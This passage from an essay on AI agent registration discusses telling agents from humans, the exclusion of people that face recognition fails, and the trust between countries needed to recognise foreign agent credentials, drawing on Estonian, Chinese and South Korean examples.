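A government could break the deadlock by starting with its own services, for example by refusing tax returns filed by unregistered agents. It could also require banks and large shops to admit only registered agents. Either measure would help honest operators prove who they are, but shops in countries without the rule could still admit unregistered agents, and small shops could ignore it.

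A more basic difficulty is that a service can't refuse unregistered agents unless it knows which visitors are agents. An agent can operate a web browser under its owner's login, and if it doesn't identify itself, it may look like a person. Estonia wants to separate the two, but a dishonest operator has good reason to pass his agent off as human. Services could catch some of these agents by their speed or behaviour. To catch the rest, they would have to make all visitors prove they are human, which would burden ordinary users as South Korea's law did. A design like China's could at least keep those users' names hidden.

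Refusal also harms people who can't register. The Chinese designers acknowledge that face recognition works less well for some demographic groups and that anyone who fails the check is shut out of the system. This is an inconvenience while few services demand a proof, but if most did, a person the scanner rejected could not use an agent for ordinary business.

These objections are strongest against a rule that covers everything agents do. For a narrow set of actions, such as moving large sums or changing official records, the service usually knows the customer already and can reasonably require the agent to be signed and registered. A fraudster would then need to steal or borrow a credential to take the most damaging actions.

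### Foreign agents

A registration helps police abroad only as far as the issuing country cooperates. If an AI agent registered in China defrauded an Estonian, the Estonian police could not order SIC to hand over a reference number. They would have to send the Chinese authorities a formal request, which is usually slow.

Yifan He and his co-authors write that no agreements exist for recognising agent identities across borders. They compare a Chinese agent's registration to a Chinese identity card, which is not valid as a travel document in Europe. If every pair of countries negotiated its own agreement, 50 countries would need 1,225 agreements (50 × 49 ÷ 2). A single treaty would be simpler, but its members would still have to trust one another's courts and identity checks.

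The paper predicts that this trust will not extend between countries where courts restrain the government and countries where they don't. A country with independent courts should refuse trace requests that don't meet its own standards, because the requesting state might be looking for a dissident rather than a fraudster. The paper predicts that agents will end up in separate blocs as a result.

A service that refuses foreign agents as unregistered loses foreign customers, as South Korean websites did when people without a registration number could not post. If it accepts every country's credentials, a fraudster can register wherever the checks are loosest or the government never answers requests, much as shipowners choose lenient flags. A country could stop recognising such a registry, as the FCC removes phone companies from its database. That would give the registry's government a reason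 to improve its checks, but honest operators registered there would lose access too.
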